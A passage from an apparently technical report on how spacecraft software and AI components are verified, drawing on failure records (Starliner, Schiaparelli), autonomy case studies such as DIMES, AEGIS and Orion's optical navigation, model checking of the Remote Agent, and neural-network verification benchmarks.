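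Prokop labelled nine incidents "unknown unknowns", meaning that the engineers could not have anticipated them with reasonable effort. Eight involved aircraft or launch vehicles. The ninth involved the crewed capsule Gemini 3, which produced less lift during its 1965 re-entry than wind-tunnel tests had predicted. By this classification, engineers could reasonably have foreseen every listed software failure on a robotic spacecraft. But Prokop made these judgements in hindsight and calls the category highly subjective.

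The percentages also depend on which incidents the teams could find. The teams did not count the missions on which comparable software worked, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the list. When NASA (2022) presented an earlier stage of the work, the team had studied 42 incidents but showed results only for the 24 with open sources. A crash that a restart fixes may never lead to a published report. If so, the list understates how often rebooting works and overstates the share of failures with wrong output.

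### Defects that remain after testing

Another way to judge conventional methods is to count the errors that remain in software after its release. Chien collected four older estimates of this residual defect rate:

| Software | Residual defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|
| Space Shuttle avionics | 0.1 |
| Leading software companies | 0.2 |
| A broader reliability survey | 1.4 |
| A survey of military systems | 5 to 55 |

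These historical figures come from separate sources, so small differences between them mean little, but they give a sense of scale. Chien puts the onboard planner for the Perseverance rover at about 56,000 lines. A program of that size would contain five or six defects at the Shuttle's rate and about 78 at the broader survey's rate.

A software defect can go unnoticed for a long time because it causes a failure only in the situation that triggers it. The Shuttle's first launch attempt in 1981 stopped 20 minutes before lift-off because the onboard computers' clocks were out of sync. According to Prokop, the error came from program changes made one and two years earlier and had a 1 in 67 chance of occurring. If that chance applied to each start-up, engineers would have needed 200 start-ups for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once.

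A defect rate per line of code has no useful equivalent for a neural network. It is also a poor measure of missing code, which adds no lines to count.

### Starliner: a flight tested in pieces

Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station on an uncrewed test flight in December 2019. The capsule was supposed to take the launch time from its Atlas V rocket. NASA explains that a coding error made the capsule synchronise its clock before the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time. The clock was off by 11 hours, according to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*. After separating from the rocket, the capsule therefore carried out the wrong manoeuvres for that stage of the flight. NASASpaceflight (2026) recounts that it fired its thrusters excessively, used much of its propellant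 and entered the wrong orbit, and that ten thrusters failed.

Boeing divided the flight into chunks and tested the software on each one, but did not run it continuously from launch to docking, a period of about 48 hours. According to IPS News, the first chunk ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, just before the error in the capsule's clock began to matter.

The clock error prompted engineers to review the software for the rest of the flight, and they found a second mistake that affected the manoeuvre for discarding the service module, which carries the main thrusters. Boeing traced it to the software's mapping of valves. Radio interference intermittently hampered the controllers, but the engineers corrected the mistake before the capsule returned, so Starliner landed safely. On a distant probe, they would have had to find the mistake and send the correction hours before it was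 needed.

In both cases, the cause was a defect in the code that conventional testing could have exposed. NASA concluded that the tests had missed the defects "despite their detectability". GeekWire reported that the review team found 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing, and SpaceNews reported that the team eventually made 80 recommendations. One was to run an end-to-end test before every flight with as much real flight hardware as possible.

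### Schiaparelli: a sensor beyond its range

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises the official inquiry, which reconstructed the failure from data the lander sent during its descent.

The Schiaparelli lander had an inertial measurement unit, a sensor that measures how fast a vehicle rotates. The software added up these measurements over time to estimate which way the lander was facing. When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung back and forth so quickly that its rotation exceeded the sensor's range, and the sensor raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software treated the rotation as constant at the sensor's limit, although the lander was swinging about 2.5 times a second. This made the estimated orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were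 almost upside down.

The error had little effect until the radar switched on nearly a minute later. The radar measured distance along the lander's axis, and the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a radar reading of 4 kilometres would have given an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres.

An onboard check detected that the radar and the inertial estimate disagreed. After five seconds, the software used the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without it. They had considered only radar faults and had given the software no way to check the orientation estimate. Because the altitude appeared to be below zero, the software released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds and switched them off about 3.7 kilometres above the ground. The lander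 hit the surface about 34 seconds later at about 150 metres per second.

After the supplier delivered the sensor, nobody tested how it behaved beyond its range. The engineers believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. At 150 degrees per second, the lander would turn only about 2 degrees in 15 milliseconds. The test bench included a model of the sensor, but engineers used it only to check electrical connections and polarity. They could not include it in closed-loop tests, in which the software's commands affect the readings it receives next.

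The simulations did not reveal the problem either. Their parachute model left out the rapid changes in the canopy's area that occur at supersonic speed. The inquiry found that these changes alone could explain the violent swinging. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a more detailed model, and in many of its runs the rotation exceeded the sensor's range.

ESA's software specialists concluded that the software had performed as expected. They found a sign error caused by an incomplete requirement, but tests after the crash showed that it had made no difference. The accident therefore came from a poor specification and an untested condition. Shortages of money and time also contributed, leading the project to drop redundant electronics and take shortcuts in fault management.

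The inquiry also noted that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have discovered the other causes. Engineers would then have treated the flight as evidence for a design with serious weaknesses. This is a reason to be cautious about any flight record, including an AI system's.

### Hakuto-R and other lunar landers

The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R lander during its descent to the Moon in 2023. Prokop's updated list attributes the loss to invalidated altitude data and classifies it as missing code, with the error arising from sensor input that engineers could reasonably have anticipated. If that classification is right, the missing test was a simulated descent in which the software rejected its altitude readings and still had to land. This diagnosis is inferred from a single line in a table and is much less certain than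 the findings on Schiaparelli.

The Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R failures suggest that no simple rule for handling doubtful sensor data is safe. Schiaparelli's software kept using data after a check had failed, while Hakuto-R's descent failed after its altitude data had become unusable. Israel's Beresheet and India's Vikram, both lunar landers, crashed in 2019. Repeated reboots shut down Beresheet's engine, and Vikram had no code to handle an unexpected change in its velocity during descent.

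### Hazards that recur across programmes

Accident reports cover only what has already gone wrong, but engineers also keep lists of hazards, the ways a vehicle could cause harm. In April 2026 NASA published an analysis of the software hazards recorded for the Orion crew capsule, the Space Launch System rocket, the planned Gateway station and other human spaceflight programmes. A generative AI system extracted every entry with a software element from a shared database.

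The same kinds of hazard recurred across programmes, including wrong commands, bad navigation data, timing faults and incorrect configuration files. So did common-cause failures, in which redundant computers running identical software all make the same error. NASA rates many of these hazards as catastrophic even when it considers them unlikely.

The categories match the accidents well. Starliner had a timing fault, and Schiaparelli's software used bad orientation data. The match shows that engineers already recognise these kinds of failure, but it doesn't show how common they are. The article gives no counts and reports no check on whether the AI system missed or misread any entries.

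The article's advice on common-cause failures also differs from Prokop's. It suggests that programmes consider different compilers, operating systems and development tools for redundant computers. Prokop expects more benefit from separate requirements and separate tests, because none of the 55 incidents came from such tools. The accidents support Prokop's view. For example, two versions of Schiaparelli's software written with different tools from the same specification would have made the same mistake.

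### Is the problem older than AI, or does AI make it worse?

The records support the view that shortcomings in verification and validation are older than AI. None of the 55 entries attributes a failure to a trained network. Hand-written programs have repeatedly passed their tests and then failed in conditions that nobody tested, or because their requirements were incomplete. NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap*, a summary of a US government report, makes the broader point that developers produce software much faster than anyone can analyse and verify it. A fair assessment would compare AI with real conventional software, which also has defects.

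The records can't show directly whether tests would miss more errors in AI than in conventional software, but they give some reasons to expect it. In a neural network, the counterpart of missing code is a gap in the training data, which reviewers can't find by reading the weights. Most networks also return an answer for any input of the right size, however unfamiliar. Their typical failure would therefore be a wrong output, which is already the most common kind of failure and the hardest to detect. Finally, a network's behaviour depends almost entirely on data. Misconfigured data caused about 15 percent of the incidents, and NASA says this factor is growing as software becomes more data-driven.

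NASA's finding about missing code is a better argument for caution about AI in safety-critical flight functions than the agency's stated reason for limiting it there. The stated reason is that AI generally uses nondeterministic algorithms, but a frozen network is deterministic.

Training could also reduce some of these errors. A network trained on many simulated parachute openings might handle a motion that no programmer had listed. But if the simulator had used Schiaparelli's parachute model, the training data would not have included the violent swinging either.

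The inquiry recommended that future landers check whether their estimated altitude is negative, and whether it has dropped from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second. These checks would catch the error whether hand-written code or a neural network produced the estimate.

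## The flight record of autonomous spacecraft functions

Accident records leave out the flights on which autonomous software worked. Chien notes that only a small fraction of space missions have carried significant autonomy software, but some of these missions are well documented. Most of the autonomous functions follow rules and formulas that people wrote. Of the NASA functions in the table, only two had learned components, and one of those ran on Earth.

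| Function | Where | How people built it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIMES: measures a lander's sideways speed | Two Mars landings, 2004 | Hand-written | The lander makes no sideways correction |
| AEGIS: picks rocks to study | Three Mars rovers | Hand-written | The rover makes fewer useful measurements |
| Autonomous Sciencecraft: plans and takes images | Earth satellite, 2004–2017 | Hand-written, with some learned image analysis | Operators plan the images |
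| Optical navigation: finds position from pictures | Orion capsule | Hand-written | Ground tracking gives the position while contact lasts |
| Onboard planner: schedules a rover's day | Perseverance, planned for 2023 | Hand-written | People write the schedule |
| Route planning with a generative model | Perseverance, December 2025 | Learned, used on Earth | People plan the route |

### A landing aid that could decline to answer

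NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in 2004 inside airbags, after a parachute and rockets had slowed each lander. Engineers could predict the vertical speed but not the crosswinds, which might push the lander sideways faster than the airbags could withstand. The Descent Image Motion Estimation System (DIMES) photographed the ground during the descent and calculated the sideways speed from how far a feature appeared to move between photos. The lander could then fire rockets to compensate.

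According to *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*, by Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, DIMES had to finish within 20 seconds, using 40 percent of the flight processor. Its probability of reporting a wrong speed had to be below 0.1 percent, but its probability of reporting no speed could be as high as 10 percent.

The two limits differ by a factor of 100 because the errors have different consequences. With no estimate, the lander comes down as it would have without DIMES and may well survive. A wrong estimate could crash a lander that would otherwise have landed safely, which would violate the engineers' principle of "do no harm".

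The DIMES developers predicted what could make an estimate wrong and designed around those hazards where they could. For the rest, the software had to detect untrustworthy estimates and discard them. It had four chances to produce a good one. If the four were independent, each could fail 56 percent of the time and DIMES would still meet the 10 percent limit, since 0.56⁴ is about 0.1. The software could therefore use strict checks that also discarded some correct estimates. The real margin was probably smaller, because a stretch of featureless ground could spoil all four attempts.

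The team tested DIMES in simulations and field tests that were as representative as possible. Under the zero-failure formula, supporting the 10 percent limit at 95 percent confidence takes 29 random trials without a failure, and supporting the 0.1 percent limit takes 2,995. Both landings succeeded, but two successes rule out only a failure probability above 78 percent, and either lander might have survived without DIMES. Confidence in the 0.1 percent figure therefore has to come from the simulations and field tests.

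Engineers could apply the same principle to a neural network by discarding its output when it seems unreliable. Deciding when to do so would be hard, because engineers can rarely list a network's hazards in advance the way the DIMES team listed those of matching two photos.

### Choosing rocks on Mars

A rover often ends its day's drive in a place that scientists have not yet seen up close, and it loses observing time if it waits for them to choose a target. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets the rover choose one itself. The software takes a wide-angle picture, outlines the rocks in it, ranks them by scientific interest and points an instrument at the highest-ranked rock. On Opportunity the instrument was a camera with a narrow field of view. On Curiosity it was one that analyses rocks with a laser and spectrometer, and Perseverance uses AEGIS with a similar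 instrument called SuperCam.

AEGIS is just under 30,000 lines of hand-written code. Its developers took the method for outlining rocks from earlier software, and scientists defined the ranking formulas. No one can say for certain which rock is the most interesting, so a tester can't mark every choice right or wrong. But a poor choice wastes only one measurement. The serious dangers are pointing a camera at the Sun and firing the laser at the rover itself, and tests for these have a clear pass or fail result.

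The developers therefore gave AEGIS its own safety checks instead of relying on the rover's. They also designed it to stop in an orderly way if something interrupted it or looked odd. Separate checks would suit a learned component too, since a network could rank the rocks while hand-written code restricted where the laser could point.

Before using AEGIS on Mars, engineers ran it on images of varied Martian terrain, in simulators of the rover's electronics and on a test rover in a large sandbox. The off-nominal tests included an image with no rocks. On Mars they introduced it gradually, letting it carry out more of the steps each time. Its success on Opportunity then helped justify using it on Curiosity.

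Prokop and colleagues report that AEGIS produced measurements the missions would otherwise have missed, and that it chose targets much better than random targeting would. Random targeting is a reasonable comparison because a rover that has to act before scientists see its pictures can otherwise only point blindly. They add that AEGIS enhanced the missions but was not essential to them, so keeping the risk low was crucial.

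### Over a dozen years on an Earth satellite

The Autonomous Sciencecraft software began in 2004 as a six-month demonstration on NASA's Earth Observing One satellite. It worked so well that it became the mission's main operations software and stayed in use until 2017. It had over 100,000 lines of code. One part analysed images on board, a planner changed the schedule to take further images when the analysis justified it, and an executive carried out the plan.

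The image analysis included a support vector machine, an older type of learned component. It learns a boundary between categories from labelled examples and classifies new data by which side they fall on. The Autonomous Sciencecraft's long service is therefore some evidence that a learned component can work in routine operations.

The safeguards around the classifier matter as much as the classifier. Before the flight, the team reviewed over 80 ways incorrect operations could harm the satellite. It then enforced the flight rules, which define what the satellite must never do, in several layers: the operators' procedures, the planner, the executive, the basic flight software and the hardware. If the classifier made a mistake, the satellite might waste an image or miss an event. The mistake could damage the satellite only if it led to a harmful command and every later layer failed to block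 that command.

Chien calls this arrangement very effective, but the layers were not fully independent. The engineers generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's descriptions of activities and resources. These checks catch plans that violate those descriptions, but if a description contains a wrong limit, the check generated from it contains the same error.

The satellite was also close to Earth, so operators could step in quickly. A later small satellite, the Intelligent Payload Experiment, used the same planner. It had no active pointing to control and its flight processor ran Linux, so the engineers' workstations were very similar to the flight environment and testing was much easier. Deep-space missions rarely allow such quick intervention or such easy testing.

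### Orion's optical navigation and its 21,322 tests

If the Orion crew capsule permanently loses contact with Earth, it can no longer receive its position from ground tracking. Its optical navigation system, OpNav, works out the capsule's position from pictures of the Earth or the Moon. Because a crew might depend on it to get home, NASA treats it as safety-critical.

The method is hand-written geometry. The edge of a sphere of radius *R*, seen from a distance *d* from its centre, makes an angle *θ* with the direction of the centre:

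sin *θ* = *R* / *d*, so *d* = *R* / sin *θ*

The Moon's radius is about 1,737 kilometres. If its edge appears half a degree from its centre, the spacecraft is about 199,000 kilometres away. The disc's position in the picture gives the Moon's direction from the spacecraft.

The actual calculation must handle bodies that are slightly flattened and only partly lit. *Artemis I Optical Navigation System Performance* (Inman, Holt and colleagues) explains that the software scans the picture along the direction of the sunlight to find the lit edge, locates that edge to a fraction of a pixel, and then rescales the coordinates so that the flattened body becomes a perfect sphere. All the edge points then make the same angle with a single line, and the software finds the line that fits them best. Engineers can check each step separately.

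Prokop and colleagues give the size of the test campaign:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Lines of flight code | 8,800 |
| Lines of test code | 35,400 |
| Unit test cases | 2,769 |
| Nominal verification cases | 16,618 |
| Off-nominal verification cases | 1,935 |
| All test cases | 21,322 |
| Nominal synthetic images | 3,382 |
| Off-nominal test images | 2,299 |

The engineers wrote four lines of test code for every line of flight code. Their unit tests covered every combination of conditions in each decision, which is more than MC/DC requires. The project's reviews and inspections found 61 major issues, 49 of them through code inspections.

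If the 21,322 cases had been random trials from flight conditions, all of them clean, they would give a strong statistical result. At 95 percent confidence, the failure probability would be below

1 − 0.05^(1/21,322) ≈ 0.00014

or about one in 7,100. Designed test cases don't support this conclusion, however many there are. Engineers chose the cases to check particular requirements, and 2,769 of them tested only small pieces of the program. The other 18,553 greatly outnumber the 5,681 test images, so many of them probably shared an image and were not independent. Off-nominal verification made up 9 percent of the cases, but nobody knows what share of a real flight will be off-nominal.

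A final result is also clean partly because the team repairs the software and repeats failed tests until the results are acceptable. The true failure rate could be lower than one in 7,100, because engineers deliberately include difficult cases that seldom occur. It could also be much higher if the spacecraft meets a condition in flight that no one included in the tests. Designed tests can reach a specific limit or rare condition that thousands of random trials might miss.

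### What Orion found in flight

NASA first used OpNav in space on Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022. Engineers had planned the flight as OpNav's final validation because synthetic images could not fully represent what the camera would see. Inman (2024) reports in *Demonstration of the Orion Optical Navigation System on Artemis I* that OpNav successfully processed all the images taken. Six sessions targeted the Earth and twenty targeted the Moon.

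For the Moon, the errors matched the preflight predictions. Hills and valleys along the Moon's edge shifted the measured size by a different amount in each session. The engineers couldn't predict each shift, but they had allowed for the effect in their error estimates.

The errors for the Earth were notably larger than predicted. The camera detects the edge of the atmosphere rather than the ground, so the software has to add some height to the Earth's radius. The engineers had few Earth pictures with accurately known positions, so they had guessed 35 kilometres. The flight data suggested about 25. At a range of 149,000 kilometres, that 10-kilometre difference makes the Earth seem about 230 kilometres too far away. When Inman and colleagues reprocessed the pictures with the lower figure, the errors shrank considerably.

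The software worked as designed, but that did not make its results accurate. Adding more test cases with the same 35-kilometre value would not have exposed the mistake. The onboard navigation filter, which combines measurements over time, detected a consistent error in the Earth measurements and corrected for about 12 kilometres of radius. The system was simple enough to explain, so engineers could then trace the rest of the problem to a single number.

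One of the 30 camera calibrations failed. OpNav calibrates its camera by comparing the stars in its pictures with a catalogue, and in one picture it misidentified a cluster of bright pixels as a star. Inman and colleagues think radiation striking the detector most likely caused the cluster. The software rejected the whole calibration because the stars no longer fitted the model well enough. This was a safe response to an abnormal input, and engineers have since changed the software so that it discards only the false star.

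The alignment between the camera and Orion's star trackers shifted by about 100 arcseconds, or about three and a half pixels, between the ground measurements and the first measurements in space. It then stayed fairly stable. Bright clouds and Antarctic ice overexposed the first Earth pictures, and the automatic exposure control shortened the exposure until it reached the camera's minimum.

NASA used the first two Earth sessions and the first two Moon sessions to certify OpNav. Engineers compared Orion's onboard position estimate with ground tracking and found it within the preset accuracy limit. From then on, OpNav would have taken over automatically if Orion had lost contact. It never had to, so the flight showed that OpNav could make good measurements while people on Earth monitored it, but did not test it as the only means of navigating home.

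Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. On Artemis I, OpNav had relied on the star trackers to know which way Orion was facing. According to a profile of two mission engineers by the US university RPI (2026), on Artemis II a program called imgAtt would instead work out the camera's direction from star patterns, in its first live test. NASA's *Artemis II Overview Timeline* (2026) scheduled an OpNav checkout about 14 hours into the flight and further sessions on later days. The Washington Examiner's *What is the Artemis II mission testing?* (2026) reported during the flight that the crew had tested star-based navigation on the first and third days.

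Accuracy results like those from Artemis I don't appear to be public yet. *Artemis II Lunar Science Data User Guide* (Baker, Banks and colleagues, 2026), which accompanies the mission's public data archive, covers the camera and other instruments. Until someone publishes an analysis, Artemis II is evidence that the crew used the new function in flight but not that it met its accuracy requirements.

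A separate test near the Moon gives some support to the general approach. *autoNGC Flight OpNav Experiment Results on CAPSTONE* reports that a small NASA spacecraft navigated on board using pictures of the Moon, the Earth and other bodies in the solar system. The test used different software, so it can't fill the gap in Orion's results.

### Planning on Perseverance and planning for it

The Perseverance rover's onboard planner has a broader role than DIMES or AEGIS. It is meant to control most of the rover's activities, including when the rover wakes and sleeps. If an activity finishes early or late, the planner can adjust the timing of later ones. A planning error could therefore affect a whole day's work.

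Chien described the planner's validation in 2022, when NASA was aiming for operational use in 2023. His account covers the preparation but not the planner's performance on Mars. The team combined unit and system tests with code walkthroughs, design reviews and automated code scans. It also ran the planner on scenarios from about a year of Perseverance's operations.

Real operating data make a much better test than scenarios that engineers invent, because they include the delays and surprises of actual days on Mars. But even a year without failures is a small sample. If each of its roughly 355 Martian days counted as an independent random trial, the zero-failure formula would only put the failure probability below about 0.8 percent a day, so the planner could still fail about three times a year. The data also cover only what happened under plans that people made. If the planner had made a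 different choice one day, the rover would have started the next day with a different amount of energy or in a different place, and the data can't show what would have followed.

In December 2025, engineers used a learned model to plan routes for the same rover. TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond* describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked with the AI company Anthropic and its Claude models, which can interpret images as well as text. The models identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital images and elevation data, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove the planned routes on 8 and 10 December.

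The model did this work on Earth, which makes its use much easier to check than an onboard system. Before the rover moves, reviewers can establish that a particular route is safe, and they don't have to show that the model will always produce a safe one. The teams of the earlier rovers had the same advantage with the ground planner MAPGEN.

The protection this gives depends on how carefully people check the route. Kevin Murphy, NASA's acting chief AI officer, told TechTarget that human judgement and validation are essential when the agency uses generative AI. That is a general policy, and it does not show which checks engineers made on these two routes before sending them. Two drives are also too few to show much about reliability. If the checks were thorough, the drives are evidence of how well the model and its reviewers work together, and the model alone might have a very different record.

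### Functions that a mission can't do without

Mission teams tried most of these functions where they could tolerate a failure. This was sensible, but it means the successes come from a selected set of tasks. Each function had a narrow job, and people or simpler procedures could usually take over if it failed. These fallbacks weaken with distance from Earth, because ground tracking and human planners both depend on contact with the spacecraft.

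NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket that carries Orion, needs autonomy because some engine failures spread too quickly for people to respond. Its fault-management software has to detect them and, if necessary, trigger an abort. Prokop and colleagues count more than 200 algorithms, over 1,600 failure scenarios and over 30,000 failure modes. The design is fairly simple, with monitors that look for problems and responses linked to them, but the number of cases makes it hard to verify.

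An abort algorithm can fail by missing a real emergency, which may kill the crew, or by reacting to a false one, which ends a healthy mission. The engineers therefore estimated how many crew losses each algorithm would prevent and compared that benefit with the risk of a false alarm. They also tested the algorithms in simulations and in a laboratory that integrates the rocket's systems. A successful launch like Artemis II's shows only that the algorithms raised no false alarm, so engineers have to determine on the ground how they would handle a real emergency.

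For the autonomous functions that Chien surveyed, engineers did most of this ground work by testing and by manually reviewing the designs and code. With a few exceptions, such as the Remote Agent's executive and critical parts of Curiosity's software, the only mathematical methods they used were automated code scans.

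## Mathematical proof: model checking and neural-network verification

An automated code scan looks for known kinds of programming mistakes, such as reading a variable before setting it. Two other methods can prove that a system never breaks a stated rule. Model checking, which suits hand-written programs, automatically searches all the states of a model of the system for violations of the rule. Neural-network verification calculates limits on a trained network's outputs over a whole range of inputs. A successful proof covers cases that no tester thought to try, as long as they fall within the model or input range that was checked.

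### Searching every order of events

Programs with several threads can fail in ways that tests rarely reveal, because the computer switches between threads as it runs and testers normally don't control the order. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion.

A model checker needs to visit each state only once, even if many orders of steps lead through it, so it does not have to try each order separately. Two ten-step threads have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, although each variable in the model can multiply that total by the number of values it can take.

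Engineers give a model checker a model of the program and a property to check. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. The checker searches the model's states for a violation. If it finds one, it lists the steps that lead to the violation so that engineers can replay them. If it visits every state without finding a violation, the property holds for the model.

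### The Remote Agent, checked in part

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center used the SPIN model checker on the Remote Agent in April and May 1997, two years before it flew on Deep Space 1. The group examined the core of the executive, which ran many tasks at once. Tasks could conflict, for example if one turned a camera on while another turned it off, so each task had to lock the condition it needed in a shared table. A background program, the daemon, compared this table with the spacecraft's actual state and interrupted any task whose condition had failed.

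The group rewrote about 3,000 lines of the language Lisp by hand as a 500-line model. The model kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details and included only a few tasks. The group then checked two properties. Every task had to release its locks before it ended, and whenever a locked condition failed, every task that relied on it eventually had to stop. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the second property has this form:

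□ (condition broken → ◇ tasks informed)

The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually".

The search exposed five errors. One broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about stopping tasks, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. Each search took 20 seconds at most and covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks. The Remote Agent's programmers thought they probably would not have found the errors otherwise.

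One of the errors was in the daemon and depended on timing:

1. The daemon checks the table and finds nothing wrong.
2. It checks a counter of new events, finds no change and prepares to sleep until the next event.
3. Before it falls asleep, a condition fails on the spacecraft and the counter goes up.
4. The daemon sleeps anyway and misses the event.

The group suggested putting the check and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt.

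In May 1999 the same pattern caused the deadlock in flight. A different part of the executive checked a counter and then waited, and an event arrived between the check and the wait. The thread that sent such events was waiting for a signal from the first thread, so neither could continue. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had not produced this timing.

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why nobody had checked that part. First, the 1997 project aimed to evaluate the technology, and the group was not assigned to verify the whole Remote Agent and lacked the resources to do it. Second, the programmers wrote the faulty code after the project ended. A proof applies to a particular version of a program, so code added later needs checking too, even when it repeats a pattern that engineers have already corrected elsewhere.

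The flight team found the cause within a day and wrote a patch. The mission decided not to send it, because the patch had undergone too little testing and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. The Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives that Friday with the error still on board. (This account puts the restart three days after the failure, while Menzies and Pecheur give two.)

### A weekend search for the deadlock

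The Ames group then tried to find the error without help from the flight team. It had the source code and knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. On Friday afternoon some members began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, which they gave to a second group without saying where the error might be. The second group wrote a simplified version in Java and ran it through Java PathFinder, which translates Java into SPIN's modelling language. On Sunday morning the tool reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

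This experiment shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspected timing error. It is weaker evidence that the tool would have found the error without that suspicion, because the group knew that an error existed and some members recognised the pattern from 1997. The 1997 search is better evidence that model checking can find unsuspected errors, because nobody knew about those five errors beforehand.

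Even then, finding no errors would have been less conclusive than finding some, because the group simplified the program informally and never proved that the model preserved every error. In the Java version, for instance, the event counter ran from 0 to 2 and then restarted, which kept the number of states small. Havelund and colleagues later used a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false facts, such as whether two counters were equal, and automatically checked that the simpler program was a sound approximation.

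All of this concerned the executive's timing. Whether the planner produced good plans was a separate question, and its search space was far larger.

### How to prove a property of a neural network

The inputs to a neural network are usually continuous, so a verification tool can't list them all. It can instead pass a range of inputs through the network and calculate a range that is certain to contain every resulting output.

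A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, and two neurons with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

*y* = relu(*x* + 1) − relu(*x*)

Suppose engineers need to prove that *y* is never more than 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the range of each term, then subtracts the bottom of the second range from the top of the first to get the highest possible *y*.

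| Range of *x* | relu(*x* + 1) | relu(*x*) | Bounds on *y* | Proves *y* ≤ 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | No |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |

Over the full range, the upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the property. It doesn't show a violation either, so the result is "unknown". Splitting the range in half gives an upper bound of 1.5 on each half, which proves the property for every *x* from 0 to 1.

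*y* is exactly 1 throughout, because both terms rise together. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this connection. Its upper bound of 2 combines the first term's value at *x* = 1 with the second's at *x* = 0, which can't occur at the same time. Splitting the range of *x* into *k* equal pieces gives an upper bound of 1 + 1/*k*. Proving that *y* stays below 1.01 would take more than 100 pieces, and no number of pieces would prove that it never exceeds 1.

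Better tools track how the terms depend on the input. In this range the first term is *x* + 1 and the second is *x*, so these tools find that the difference is 1 without any splitting. Larger networks are harder because many neurons switch between zero and a positive output within the range, and the tool has to approximate them or treat the cases separately.

### How the boxes multiply

If the tool cuts each of *n* inputs into *k* pieces, each combination of pieces forms a box, and the tool has to check all *kⁿ* boxes.

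| Inputs | Boxes with 2 pieces each | Boxes with 10 pieces each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 (position and velocity in a plane) | 16 | 10,000 |
| 6 (rotation and orientation of a body) | 64 | 1 million |
| 12 (full motion of an aircraft) | 4,096 | 1 trillion |
| 10,000 (a grey image of 100 × 100 pixels) | about 10³⁰¹⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

Tools reduce the number of boxes by splitting only where it helps. ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a pendulum with only two variables for which one tool used 35 × 40 = 1,400 boxes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated quadrotor with twelve variables, six of them uncertain at the start. One tool used 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 1,024 boxes and took about 58 minutes to prove that the quadrotor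 would reach and hold its target height.

### A docking problem that tools could not settle

For a controller, engineers usually care about what the vehicle does over time. The tool starts with a set of possible positions and velocities and calculates the commands the network could output. From these it calculates where the vehicle could be a moment later, then repeats the process. Any overestimate at one step enlarges the set for the next.

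In the competition's docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another in a plane. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, sets the thrust once a second. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit for 40 seconds:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2*n* × distance, with *n* = 0.001027

At the start, the distance along each axis is between 70 and 106 metres and the velocity along each axis is between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second.

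In 2026 no tool proved that the network always obeys the limit. CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds and JuliaReach after 7.5 seconds. Neither had run out of time. CORA's calculated set had grown too large to be useful, even though the simulated flights looked stable. No tool had solved the benchmark in the 2025 competition either.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting conditions probably contribute too. At the nearest corner of the starting region, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and the limit is 0.403 metres per second. The highest starting speed is 0.396 metres per second, so an overestimate of 0.008 metres per second there is enough to prevent a proof.

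JuliaReach proved the property after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. The highest starting speed was then 0.198, which is within the limit at any distance. But the proof covers only a quarter of the original starting states.

Tools did better on an attitude-control benchmark, in which a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons turns a rigid body. In 2026 three tools proved within eight seconds of computing that the body would avoid a specified unsafe state for three seconds. The proofs covered a box of starting states only 0.01 wide in each of the six variables. Covering a box ten times as wide in every variable would take a million boxes of that size.

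*Closing the Loop* (September 2026) applies a method that splits sets and calculates bounds to the same two benchmarks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) adapts the docking problem so that a conventional controller does the basic steering and a neural network adds a correction.

### Proving that a spacecraft will eventually dock

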